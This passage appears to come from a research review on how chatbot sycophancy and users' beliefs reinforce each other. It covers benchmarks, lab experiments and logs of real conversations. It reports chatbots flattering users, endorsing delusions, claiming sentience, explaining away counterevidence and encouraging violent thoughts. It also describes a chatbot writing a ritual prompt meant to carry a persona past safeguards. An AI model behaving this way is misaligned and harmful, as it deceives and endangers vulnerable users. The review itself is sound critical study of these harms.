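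GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro showed the highest risk, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. The safer models became more cautious as the conversation got longer, while the unsafe ones became less reliable. GPT-4o, for example, denied having emotions or consciousness at the start, but by the end described itself as "an emergent mind" that had arisen from its dialogue with Lee.

A long context therefore does not push every model in the same direction. This may be because each model continues from its own earlier replies in the context, whether those were objections or concessions.

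*DelusionEval* (2026) also found large differences between more recent models. On four measures of delusional behaviour, where higher is worse, Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 12.3 and 51.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a minimal setting between 32.1 and 68.5, and Grok 4.20 between 62.3 and 85.3. On the most common kind of sycophancy, however, Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 scored almost the same, at 73.8 and 76.6. A model can apparently flatter users often and still endorse delusions much less than another model does.

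### Limits of simulated users

Simulations and scripts let researchers hold one side of a conversation fixed while changing the other, which they cannot do with real conversations. In psychosis-bench, every model receives the same messages, so differences in their replies cannot be due to the user.

But a fixed script also breaks the feedback loop. Garfinkel fixed the counsellor's answers, so the students' explanations could not affect them. Psychosis-bench instead fixes the user's messages, so the chatbot's replies cannot affect the user. Even if a chatbot challenges a delusion convincingly, the next message still expresses a stronger one. The test can measure how a chatbot responds to a delusion, but not how much a good reply would help the user or a bad one would harm them.

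A simulated user that responds to the chatbot restores the feedback loop, but the chatbots being tested then no longer receive the same messages. In Spiral-Bench, a chatbot that endorses an early idea may make later messages from Kimi K2, the simulated user, more extreme and therefore harder to handle. Through this feedback, a small difference between two chatbots could become a large difference in their scores, which makes the scores a poor measure of how much the chatbots initially differed.

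The choice of simulated user also affects which models look safe. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best results of the eight models on psychosis-bench but did poorly on Spiral-Bench. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that the model also did well in a separate test with different personas. Its author concludes that Claude is susceptible to Spiral-Bench's type of user but not to the personas in the separate test.

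Spiral-Bench's simulated user is instructed to be suggestible, which helps expose a chatbot's weaknesses. In the two-line illustration, this corresponds to a high value of *a*, the strength with which the user's belief follows the chatbot's assertion. The results cannot show what value of *a* is realistic for people, or how often real conversations spiral.

A simulated user may also be too agreeable because it is a language model. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, models often changed their stated views after talking with another model. When two models converge on a false belief, part of the cause may be a tendency to defer that both learned in training. A human user might instead lose interest, ask a friend or close the chat.

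Some researchers have tried to make simulated users more realistic. *AI Psychosis* (2026) has a language model imitate the writing of real Reddit users in conversations with GPT-5 and two smaller models, and scores each of the simulated user's messages for delusional language. In one paraphrased conversation, GPT-5 told the simulated user that their account sounded "like memory rather than fantasy". But a model can copy how someone writes without its stated beliefs changing the way that person's would.

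MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes how experts rate the scenarios, the simulated conversations and the judge model's verdicts. Their ratings can catch implausible dialogue, but researchers would still have to compare simulated users with people in the same situation to find out whether their beliefs change in similar ways.

### Whose error comes first

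These tests mainly concern sycophancy towards a user's belief, since none of them deliberately starts from a chatbot's error. The employee in the paranoia simulation suspects the team before the chatbot has written anything, and the scripted user in psychosis-bench introduces the delusion. The employee's suspicion may not be false, since the team could have left the employee out on purpose.

Spiral-Bench comes closest to an exception because some of its conversations begin with open-ended intellectual exploration, so the chatbot could be the first to make a false claim. In the version that Kirgis and colleagues used, "delusion reinforcement" covers both treating a delusional premise as true and introducing pseudoscience, so one score combines agreement with the user's errors and the chatbot's own errors. Paech's software saves the transcripts, so researchers could look for conversations in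 which the chatbot erred first and the simulated user then defended the error.

They could also build a test around such errors, using the design of *Lost in Delusion* (2026). The paper draws on 40 case reports to create 30 simulated personas, and pairs each delusional conversation with a matching one without the delusion to isolate the effect of the delusional framing. An experiment on the Ontario error could pair a conversation in which the simulated user is instructed to explain each odd answer with one in which the user is instructed to continue the task without comment.

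Comparing the two conversations over twenty turns would show whether new reasons make the chatbot's errors grow, which a single-reply test cannot do.

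## Experiments with people over repeated exchanges

Researchers have measured how far judgement shifts in people who make hundreds of decisions alongside an AI system or chat with one about a quarrel. Simulated users cannot show this, even over a twenty-turn conversation. In most of the experiments with people, the AI's answers were fixed beforehand, so people could learn from the AI but not influence it.

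### How a small bias grew

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how a slight human bias passed into an AI system and back to people. Their experiments involved 1,401 participants altogether. The main experiment had three stages, with different people in each.

In the first stage, 50 people each saw 100 groups of twelve faces. Each group appeared for half a second, and people judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people gave that answer 53.1 per cent of the time. Most of this bias came from the early trials.

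In the second stage, Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It classified 65.3 per cent of them as "more sad", so its bias was about five times as large as the bias in its training data. When they trained the same type of network on the correct answers instead, it was 96 per cent accurate and almost unbiased.

The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose people call a certain kind of ambiguous group "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A network that must give one answer per group, and that training rewards for matching people's answers, does best by following the majority every time:

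answer "more sad" if P(people answer "more sad" | faces) > 0.5.

A narrow majority among people then becomes the network's answer in every case. Two further tests support this explanation. When Glickman and Sharot switched 3 per cent of the correct answers to "more sad", the network's bias was also 3 points. When they used random answers, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", the network classified every group as sad.

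In the third stage, 50 new people first judged 150 groups alone and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more groups. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.7 per cent of the trials where the network's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3 per cent of those where it matched.

The more important measure is people's first answer to each group, which they gave before seeing the network's. The share of these first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7 per cent at the start of this stage to 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks. Copying the network's answers would not explain this rise, so people had begun to judge new faces with the network's bias.

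In the two-line illustration of the loop, *b* would be about 5, the factor by which the network multiplied the human bias. The value of *a* would be about 0.75, the share of the network's bias that people showed in the last block. The product is about 3.7, so the bias would at first keep growing if people's answers in each round trained the next network. But nobody ran a second round, and a network that already classifies every group as sad cannot become more biased.

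Glickman and Sharot call this process a feedback loop, but the bias passed only from one group to the network and then to a second group. The network's answers did not depend on anything the second group did, and nobody gave reasons for an answer. The experiment therefore covers the first error and how people absorb it, but not people's rationalisations or how a model responds to them.

### Human partners and the label "AI"

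Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network to find out whether participants would have picked up the bias from anyone. Fifty people studied answers from the first stage and then judged ten new groups of faces each. They answered "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, not significantly more often than the people they had learnt from. Another 50 people then saw these answers presented as their partner's.

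Two further groups of 50 received a false description of their partner. One saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person, and the other saw people's answers but thought they came from an AI. The table shows how often people in each group changed their answer when their partner disagreed, and how much more often their first answer was "more sad" than when they worked alone.

| Source of the answers | What people were told | Changed answer after disagreement | Increase in "more sad" answers |
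|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label strongly affected whether people gave in immediately. When they believed an AI had disagreed with them, they did so about a third of the time, regardless of who had produced the answer. This fits the earlier finding that people try harder to accept an odd answer when they think its source is competent.

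The gradual change in people's own judgement depended more on the answers than on their label. Under either label, the network's answers produced a larger bias than people's answers did, although the label "AI" made the bias grow faster.

The experiment shows that this network influenced participants more than a pool of slightly biased people did, but the reason may have little to do with its being an AI. The network's answers were more biased than the human ones (65 per cent "more sad" against 55) and probably more consistent. Each participant's human "partner" was also a mixture of 50 people, with six answers from each. A single colleague with a strong and steady bias might have had as much influence as the network.

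### Accurate advice and unnoticed influence

An accurate AI can improve people's judgement in the same way. In a second experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed 120 people a cloud of moving dots and asked what percentage were moving to the right. After a round alone, each person did 30 trials with each of three simple algorithms. One always gave the correct percentage, one overestimated it by 25 percentage points on average, and one made random errors of about the same size in both directions.

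People again gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's. They also decided how much weight to give the algorithm in a joint answer before seeing its estimate, so they had to rely on their general impression of the algorithm.

With the biased algorithm, which was off by 25 points to the right, people's average error in that direction rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. People's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate algorithm. In a follow-up study, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five rounds. Their estimates shifted to the right by an average of 5 points, and the shift grew over time.

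Afterwards, people rated how much each algorithm had influenced them. They rated the accurate one highest, and their ratings of the biased and random ones did not differ significantly. But only the biased algorithm had shifted their estimates to the right. Glickman and Sharot also calculate that it influenced people as much as the accurate one did. That comparison is less certain, because a shift in one direction and a reduction in error are different quantities.

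People who don't notice an influence have no reason to look for an outside check, so the result is relevant to the feedback loop even though the algorithms followed a fixed rule and the participants gave no explanations.

A third experiment involved even less interaction. Fifty people looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed White men. They picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4 per cent of trials before seeing the pictures and 38.2 per cent afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns hardly changed its choices. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these effects last.

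### Advice that reinforced or challenged stereotypes

In the experiments on faces and dots, people moved towards whatever the AI showed them. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still happens when the advice contradicts a bias people already have. They ran four experiments with 782 participants.

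People looked at photographs of strangers and chose the character traits that best fitted their first impression. An earlier study had rated how strongly each trait is associated with stereotypes of men or of women. In the first 24 trials people chose alone, and in all four experiments they tended to choose male-typed traits for men and female-typed traits for women. In the next 24 they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them all in advance.

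Advice that matched the stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than before. Advice that recommended female-typed traits for men and male-typed traits for women led people to choose against the stereotypes. The software had assigned people to the groups at random, and the groups started with similar biases and did the same task, so the direction of the change depended on the direction of the advice.

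Allan and colleagues also measured how much of the bias in the advice appeared in people's choices. A value of 1 means people's choices were as biased as the advice, and 0 means they showed no bias.

| Form of the advice | Reinforcing advice | Challenging advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted traits (first experiment) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Highlighted traits (repeat) | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Descriptions by GPT-3.5, told to use the exact traits | 0.51 | 0.45 |
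| Descriptions by GPT-3.5, worded freely | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Allan and colleagues conclude that advice works less well when it challenges a stereotype than when it reinforces one. But some of this gap could come from how they calculated it. The score for reinforcing advice includes the bias people already had, while challenging advice must cancel that bias before it scores above zero. Advice that shifted people's judgments equally in both directions would therefore still produce a gap. There is better evidence of resistance for men's faces, where people accepted challenging advice less often than reinforcing advice. For women's faces, they accepted both equally often.

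The last two experiments replaced the highlighted traits with descriptions of about 30 words that GPT-3.5 had written around the same traits. This made challenging advice significantly more persuasive, but not reinforcing advice. Elaboration may therefore help an output that conflicts with the user's beliefs more than one that agrees with them. The descriptions gave no evidence for the traits, so fluent wording alone may have made the advice more persuasive. However, this comparison is between separate experiments with different participants.

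People in this experiment could see the advice when they made their choices, unlike participants in the face-judgement experiment. The results show how far they followed it but not whether their own impressions had changed, since nobody tested them again without it. There is also no correct answer to what a stranger's face reveals about their character, so a stronger stereotype is a bias but cannot be scored as an error. As in the experiments by Glickman and Sharot, the researchers varied only the AI's output, and nothing people did affected the next recommendation.

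### Reasons that return through the user

People can also adopt an AI's reasons. In *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, Buck, Knehr and colleagues (2025) studied people who give feedback to an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. People can mark a label as right or wrong. They can also give feedback on the AI's reasoning, for example by identifying the parts of the picture that should have determined the label. Developers value feedback on reasoning, which Buck and colleagues call *rationale feedback*, because it could teach a model why an answer is wrong.

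In a randomised online experiment, one group saw only the AI's predictions, while the other also saw an automatically generated explanation of each one. People who saw the explanations engaged more with the task, and the content of their feedback more closely resembled the AI's reasoning.

This is the closest laboratory evidence that a model's reasons can return to it through the user. Suppose a classifier labels a husky as a wolf because of snow in the background, and its explanation highlights the snow. A user who has seen the explanation may then mention the snow in their feedback. To a developer, this looks like independent confirmation that snow matters, although the user got the idea from the classifier. The same evidence is counted twice, as in Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in.

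If the AI's reasoning is sound, good feedback should resemble it, so closer resemblance is not always harmful. An explanation may also draw people's attention to the right part of the picture. To show that feedback had returned an error to the AI, an experiment would have to examine separately the cases where the AI's reasoning was wrong.

Buck and colleagues varied whether people saw the model's reasons, then examined the reasons people gave in return. Their result therefore concerns the user's part of the loop and does not show how a model would respond to the feedback. The model also supplied the reasons, whereas in the Ontario example the analyst invented the explanation.

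### Sycophantic advice about real conflicts

When a chatbot replies to what people write, it can also respond to their reasons. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied *social sycophancy* both in such conversations and in single replies that people only read. Social sycophancy means affirming the user's actions and self-image as well as their factual claims.

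They first tested how common it is, using 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, 11 models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of cases. In one example quoted by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been acceptable to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. The top-voted human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

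Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared the effects of sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. In two, people imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had blamed in one of four disputes, and read a single prepared reply. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had set up to be either sycophantic or not. Everyone rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much sycophancy changed these ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

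| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people already had a firm view of a conflict they had lived through. The live chat is also the most realistic of the three experiments. But nobody independently judged the real disputes, while the imagined ones came with a verdict from Reddit, so some people who became more certain that they were right may have been right.

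Neither the style nor the label made a significant difference to these two ratings. A sycophantic reply had about the same effect whether people thought a person or an AI had written it. In the face-judgement experiment, by contrast, the label "AI" made people much more likely to give way. People may expect a machine to be good at averaging faces but have no such expectation about quarrels.

Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. These participants resemble the naive user in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, who treats every reply as an impartial report. Cheng and colleagues measured perceptions of objectivity rather than assigning them, so participants may have considered the adviser objective because they liked its reply.

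In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the replies' effect. Sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A chatbot could therefore make someone more certain by leaving out the other person's side of the dispute, without saying anything false, much like the factual sycophant in the simulations.

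The live chat came closer to a complete loop than the experiments with fixed answers. Each reply could depend on everything the person had written, including their reasons, and the person could respond in turn. But the conversations started from the person's own view of the conflict, so the loop did not begin with an error by the model. If people rationalised anything, it was probably their own behaviour. The experiment varied how readily the chatbot took their side. Because it measured their views only after the last turn, it cannot show whether their certainty grew with each reply or jumped after the first.

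### Trust and the wish to return

People trusted the source of the sycophantic advice more and were more willing to use it again. According to the preprint, they also rated the quality of its replies about 9 per cent higher, in both the imagined disputes and the live chat.

Cheng and colleagues warn that this preference could create a slower loop, in which people return to the chatbot that agrees with them and developers who train on users' approval make later models more agreeable. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, make a similar argument about mental health and cite Glickman and Sharot as evidence that AI can shape judgement over time. The experiments support the first step, because participants said they would return. The researchers did not follow them to see whether they did, or whether later conversations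 made them even more certain.

Hopkins and colleagues describe one much longer experiment, in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. Since people decided how long to chat, loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of resulting from it. The outcomes concerned wellbeing, so they do not show whether false beliefs grew.

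### The friend a person would otherwise have asked

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin accepts that the experiments by Cheng and colleagues measure the difference between a more and a less sycophantic AI, but he objects to concluding from this that sycophantic AI is harmful. Someone who did not ask a chatbot about a quarrel would probably confide in a partner, friend or colleague, who may also take their side. The human replies that Cheng and colleagues used as a benchmark came from strangers on Reddit and from advice columnists, who have less reason to be kind.

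Tappin cites other studies in which the choice of comparison changed the result. In one experiment, 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger, while watching YouTube or sitting alone did not reduce it. In another, people who asked ChatGPT about crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but did no better than those who searched the internet.

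The objection is sound about the overall effect of chatbots on society. It does not affect the finding that a more affirming reply leaves people more certain, because people were assigned at random to the two kinds of reply. Comparing two chatbots is also more useful for studying the feedback loop than comparing a chatbot with a friend, because it isolates the effect of the chatbot's behaviour.

Tappin's criticism of the non-sycophantic chatbot matters more here. In one experiment, it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference in people's certainty could arise because the sycophantic chatbot raised it, because the condemning one lowered it, or both. The effect of sycophancy compared with a neutral reply may therefore be smaller than the figures in the table.

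The experiment with labels partly answers the question about friends. The same words had a similar effect when people believed another person had written them, so an equally flattering friend might do as much harm. It would then matter how often friends affirm people who are in the wrong, which Cheng and colleagues did not measure. They point out that chatbots can give such replies to far more people than any human adviser could. A friend may also know the other person in the quarrel, or ask a week later how the apology went, which would bring in information from outside the conversation.

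## Records of real conversations

The live chats about personal conflicts lasted eight turns, but some people talk to a chatbot for months. Logs of those conversations record what both sides wrote without a script.

Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who reported that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Mehta and colleagues used the same logs to estimate how strongly users' and chatbots' messages influence each other.

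### Nineteen people who reported harm

The participants answered a survey or came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some of them after investigating the events described in their logs. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, and they had no comparison group. They can therefore describe delusional spirals but cannot show how these differ from other long conversations, in which chatbots may praise users just as constantly.

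One person contributed 121,415 messages, 31 per cent of the total, and another only 125. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067. GPT-4o wrote most of the replies for which the model is known, and newer chatbots may behave differently.

In nine of the logs, the user developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light. Nine logs included discussions of AI sentience. Six contained rituals, such as a special greeting meant to confirm the chatbot's identity, and in three the user felt watched.

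The researchers often saw the chatbot rephrase a user's idea, extend it and say it had grand implications. When one user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot called this a huge potential angle for AI research and philosophy. The user then had a larger claim to respond to than their own.

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who had been through such spirals. Moore and colleagues report that these accounts support what they found in the logs.

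### Coding the messages

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a user's endorsement of a delusion. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read every message, along with the three before it, and gave it a score from 0 to 10 for how well it matched each code. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the rest.

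To check the results, three of the researchers rated the same 560 messages, 20 for every code. Half were chosen from those Gemini had flagged and half were random. Gemini's agreement with the human majority, measured by kappa, was 0.566. The human raters' agreement with each other was not much higher, at 0.613 on a related measure.

Agreement was lower on the random half, with a kappa of 0.448. The human majority found a match in 25 of those 280 messages. Gemini flagged 49, but only 19 of them correctly. Many of the study's rates may therefore be too high.

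The table gives the main rates, averaged over participants so that the heaviest users do not dominate. Each kappa rests on only 20 messages.

| What the message contains | Share of that side's messages | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 0.50 |
| Chatbot uses metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 0.89 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 0.24 |
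| Chatbot summarises what the user said | 36.3% | 0.36 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 0.49 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 0.89 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 0.40 |
| Chatbot explains away counterevidence | 2.7% | not measurable |

For some codes, averaging across participants gives a very different rate from pooling all messages. The chatbot expressed romantic interest in 9.1 per cent of its messages for the average participant, but in about a fifth of all chatbot messages. A few people with very long logs account for most of the gap.

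Chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as users did. This does not show that the chatbots introduced the delusions, and part of the difference may be because a long reply is more likely to contain a matching sentence. The rate for grand significance is especially doubtful, because in the check, the majority vote of the human reviewers confirmed only four of the 13 messages Gemini had flagged.

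The preprint also gives two figures for sycophancy, more than 80 per cent of chatbot messages in its introduction and more than 70 per cent in its results section. Moore and colleagues repeat the lower figure in their summary of the published version, so it is the better one to use. Even the lower figure relies on a broad definition of sycophancy, which includes every message that summarises what the user said, as a good listener might.

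The summary also reports signs of delusion in more than 45 per cent of all messages. This figure is much higher than the two rates for endorsing a delusion because the category includes metaphysical themes and false claims about the chatbot's abilities. *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, a university news article from Stanford HAI, describes the material as 19 conversations, but 19 is the number of people.

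The preprint also gives two figures, 17 and 33.3 per cent, for how often chatbots encouraged users who expressed violent thoughts. The summary gives the higher one. The 17 per cent may be a mix-up with the 16.7 per cent of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. All these percentages are based on 82 messages, and only two participants wrote five or more of them.

The main gap for studying the feedback loop is that no code records whether a user was rationalising, so the rates don't measure how often users defended a chatbot's mistake. The closest code covers chatbots that explain away counterevidence. In one example, a test had failed to find a factor of a number, and the chatbot replied that they were "still in Phase 1 of physical verification". Human raters agreed on this code no better than chance, and the check contained no confirmed case.

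### Which behaviours go with longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also examined which messages occurred in conversations that went on for longer. For each code, they fitted the equation

log *R* = β₀ + β₁*A* + β₂*f* + ε,

where *R* is the number of messages remaining, *A* is 1 if the current message matches the code and 0 otherwise, and *f* is the fraction of the conversation already completed. The last term, ε, is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The exponential of β₁ estimates how many times longer the rest of the conversation is when the message matches.

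The remaining conversation was more than twice as long when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. It was also longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient, claimed abilities it did not have, or gave the user's ideas grand significance.

It would be easy to conclude that these messages kept people talking, but the equation cannot show this. If a conversation has *N* messages in total, then

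*R* = *N*(1 − *f*).

When the equation compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations, it is comparing the total lengths of those conversations. Halfway through, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left and a conversation of ten has five, whatever anyone has just written. A declaration of love that appeared only because two people had already exchanged 400 messages would still seem to predict that many more would follow.

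The result therefore shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Romance may prolong a conversation, a long conversation may lead to romance, or loneliness may cause both. The equation also has no term for differences between participants, so a few people with long romantic conversations could account for much of the effect. A better comparison would take conversations that had all reached, say, fifty messages and count how many more messages followed. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they found only correlations and that other studies would have to establish causes.

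They also measured what followed particular messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the baseline. This is better evidence that chatbots respond in kind, because it accounts for the order of messages. But the baseline comes from all participants' messages, and a user and chatbot already in a romantic role-play would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had started it.

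### How common the pattern is

A sample of nineteen volunteers cannot show how many users have such conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, recorded over one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

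They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For beliefs, they called the potential for distortion severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or gave fabricated information, and moderate if it validated a questionable belief or failed to challenge a misperception. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) showed severe potential to distort beliefs. About one in 2,100 (0.048 per cent) showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships because of it. Most still held the belief and so expressed no regret.

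Sharma and colleagues consider the second figure a lower limit, because people may act on a false belief without ever telling the chatbot. But errors in the ratings could push the figures up. Severe cases are so rare that wrongly flagging one ordinary conversation in 1,300 as severe would double their apparent rate. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that measure, rating a moderate case as severe counts as a success.

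The rates are also per conversation, not per person. Participants in the study by Moore and colleagues averaged about 250 conversations each, so one person in a spiral could account for many of the flagged conversations. Still, a small rate can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

The researchers had Claude summarise 7,200 of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, then sorted the summaries into 132 groups. The most common cause was Claude sycophantically validating what the user already believed. The second most common was false precision, in which Claude gave specific answers to questions nobody could answer. Outright fabrication was rare.

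Most users in these conversations sought validation and built on what Claude had confirmed, while few tested it against reality. In most cases, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Conversations in which people asked Claude for moral verdicts or let it make personal decisions mostly remained stable. Beliefs about what is true may therefore be more likely to escalate, perhaps because each confirmed belief can support another. These proportions are rough, because the researchers coded each group as a whole and applied the result to every conversation in it.

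The findings suggest that most conversations of this kind begin with the user's belief rather than an error by the model. False precision may be an exception. If Claude confidently states what an absent friend is thinking, the claim comes from the model, and the user may then find reasons to believe it.

Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the concern that training on approval can favour agreement. Conversations with this potential became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not know whether the increase came from changes in the models, the users or the kinds of people who gave ratings.

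OpenAI has also published estimates, but Moore and colleagues describe them as estimates of how many users show mental health problems such as suicidal intentions. A user can have such problems without a chatbot having contributed to them.

### Errors in ordinary work

Sharma and colleagues found that the risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent of those about health, had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. The rate was below 1 per cent in software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all use.

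The feedback loop may be more common at work than these rates suggest. The first filter removed purely technical conversations, and the rating scale classed a failure to correct a mistaken statistic as a mild problem, which these rates exclude. The study could have left out the Ontario conversation, even though the forecast was a third too high.

A study of ordinary work would have to start from the model's errors and follow what users did next. They might correct the error, ignore it, accept it or explain why it made sense. The frequency of the loop would then be

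*P*(loop) = *P*(*e*) · *P*(*r* | *e*) · *P*(*g* | *e*, *r*),

where *e* is a first error, *r* is a rationalisation by the user and *g* is growth of the error because of that rationalisation. Logs could supply the first two probabilities if reviewers knew the right answers. The third would require replaying conversations without the rationalisation.

None of the studies of everyday logs described earlier provides the second probability, which matters most for rationalisation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real conversations in which users had complained about an answer, so they left out everyone who explained an error away. The reviewers of programming conversations in WildChat looked for users' misconceptions about the software but did not count how users responded to its mistakes.

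### A chatbot's message as its next input

One case collected by Moore and colleagues shows part of the loop unusually clearly. A participant who had repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one that described the character as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed".

The participant pasted this message into several new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot eventually claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and told the participant, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding."

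In any long conversation, a model's earlier answers are part of its context. Mehta and colleagues found that once a chatbot's influence on itself rose, it tended to stay high for up to 17 of the chatbot's later messages. Starting a new chat would normally interrupt that influence, but here the participant restored it by pasting an earlier answer into new conversations.

Pasting the chatbot's answer into the next conversation also turned it into a user message, which the model had reason to follow. Under rules like OpenAI's, a chatbot's own answers have no authority to direct the model.

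Conditioning is enough to explain why the personality came back, since a model that reads a detailed description of a character will often write as that character. Someone who hoped the same being would return could take this as evidence that it had, and the chatbot's talk of emergence supported that interpretation.

The revisions may have strengthened the effect. If the participant kept the wordings that produced the most striking replies, the message would have become better at producing such replies, even if the model did not change. The published summary of the case does not explain how the participant chose the revisions.

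The case meets only part of the test for a complete loop. The chatbot made the claim about emergent behaviour, but the process started with a character description that the participant had requested, not with a factual error. The summary quotes no reason the participant gave for believing the claim, and no comparison shows what the revisions added. Researchers could test this by sending the original message, the revised versions and a plain character description to new chats many times, and counting how often the model claimed to be conscious.

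Pasted text also complicates the coding. Gemini received only the three preceding messages, so it could not recognise text from another conversation. If the pasted message matched a code, the match would count as the user's, although the chatbot had written most of the words.

### Who stated the belief first

In another case, the chatbot clearly made the first error. It gave a participant a wrong explanation during discussions of physics, and the participant came to believe they had used it to invent a way of seeing into the future. They decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. The participant had turned a mistake about physics into an invention, much as the analyst turned a remark about one month into a rule about every month.

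A second participant invited an extraordinary answer by asking for mind-blowing insights into philosophy and reality. The chatbot responded with increasingly baseless physics and created a framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together.

In a third case, a participant showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot, rather than the participant, explained this evidence away, and it persuaded the participant that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress.

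Some users also made excuses for the chatbot. One told it that if it had lied, this was because "you didn't know you were lying", and decided to remain its friend. Garfinkel's students similarly protected their trust in the counsellor by supposing that he lacked information. But another user, who complained that the chatbot sometimes claimed to have access to certain material and sometimes denied it, no longer knew what to believe.

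These accounts are the researchers' short summaries, and they do not show how often chatbots made the first error. None of the three log studies systematically traces whether the person or the chatbot first stated a belief.

Mehta and colleagues come closest, because they studied who drives delusions. Their test of whether the chatbot influenced the user is based on *Granger causality*, which establishes only that one thing helps to predict another, not where a belief came from.

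The labels in that study do not mark new ideas, so a user's message about telepathy and a chatbot's reply about time travel would look the same. The model that assigned the labels also read the three preceding messages, which could make neighbouring labels more alike than the messages themselves. Mehta and colleagues did not examine the effect of refusals and corrections, so their results do not show whether a chatbot that objected could stop a spiral.

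Even a careful reader would have difficulty tracing a belief to its source. ChatGPT saves a conversation as a tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for another answer. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each tree and left out hidden messages, which the user never saw but could have affected the replies. An idea that seems to come from the chatbot might have come from a hidden message, an abandoned branch, or an earlier conversation the participant did not share.

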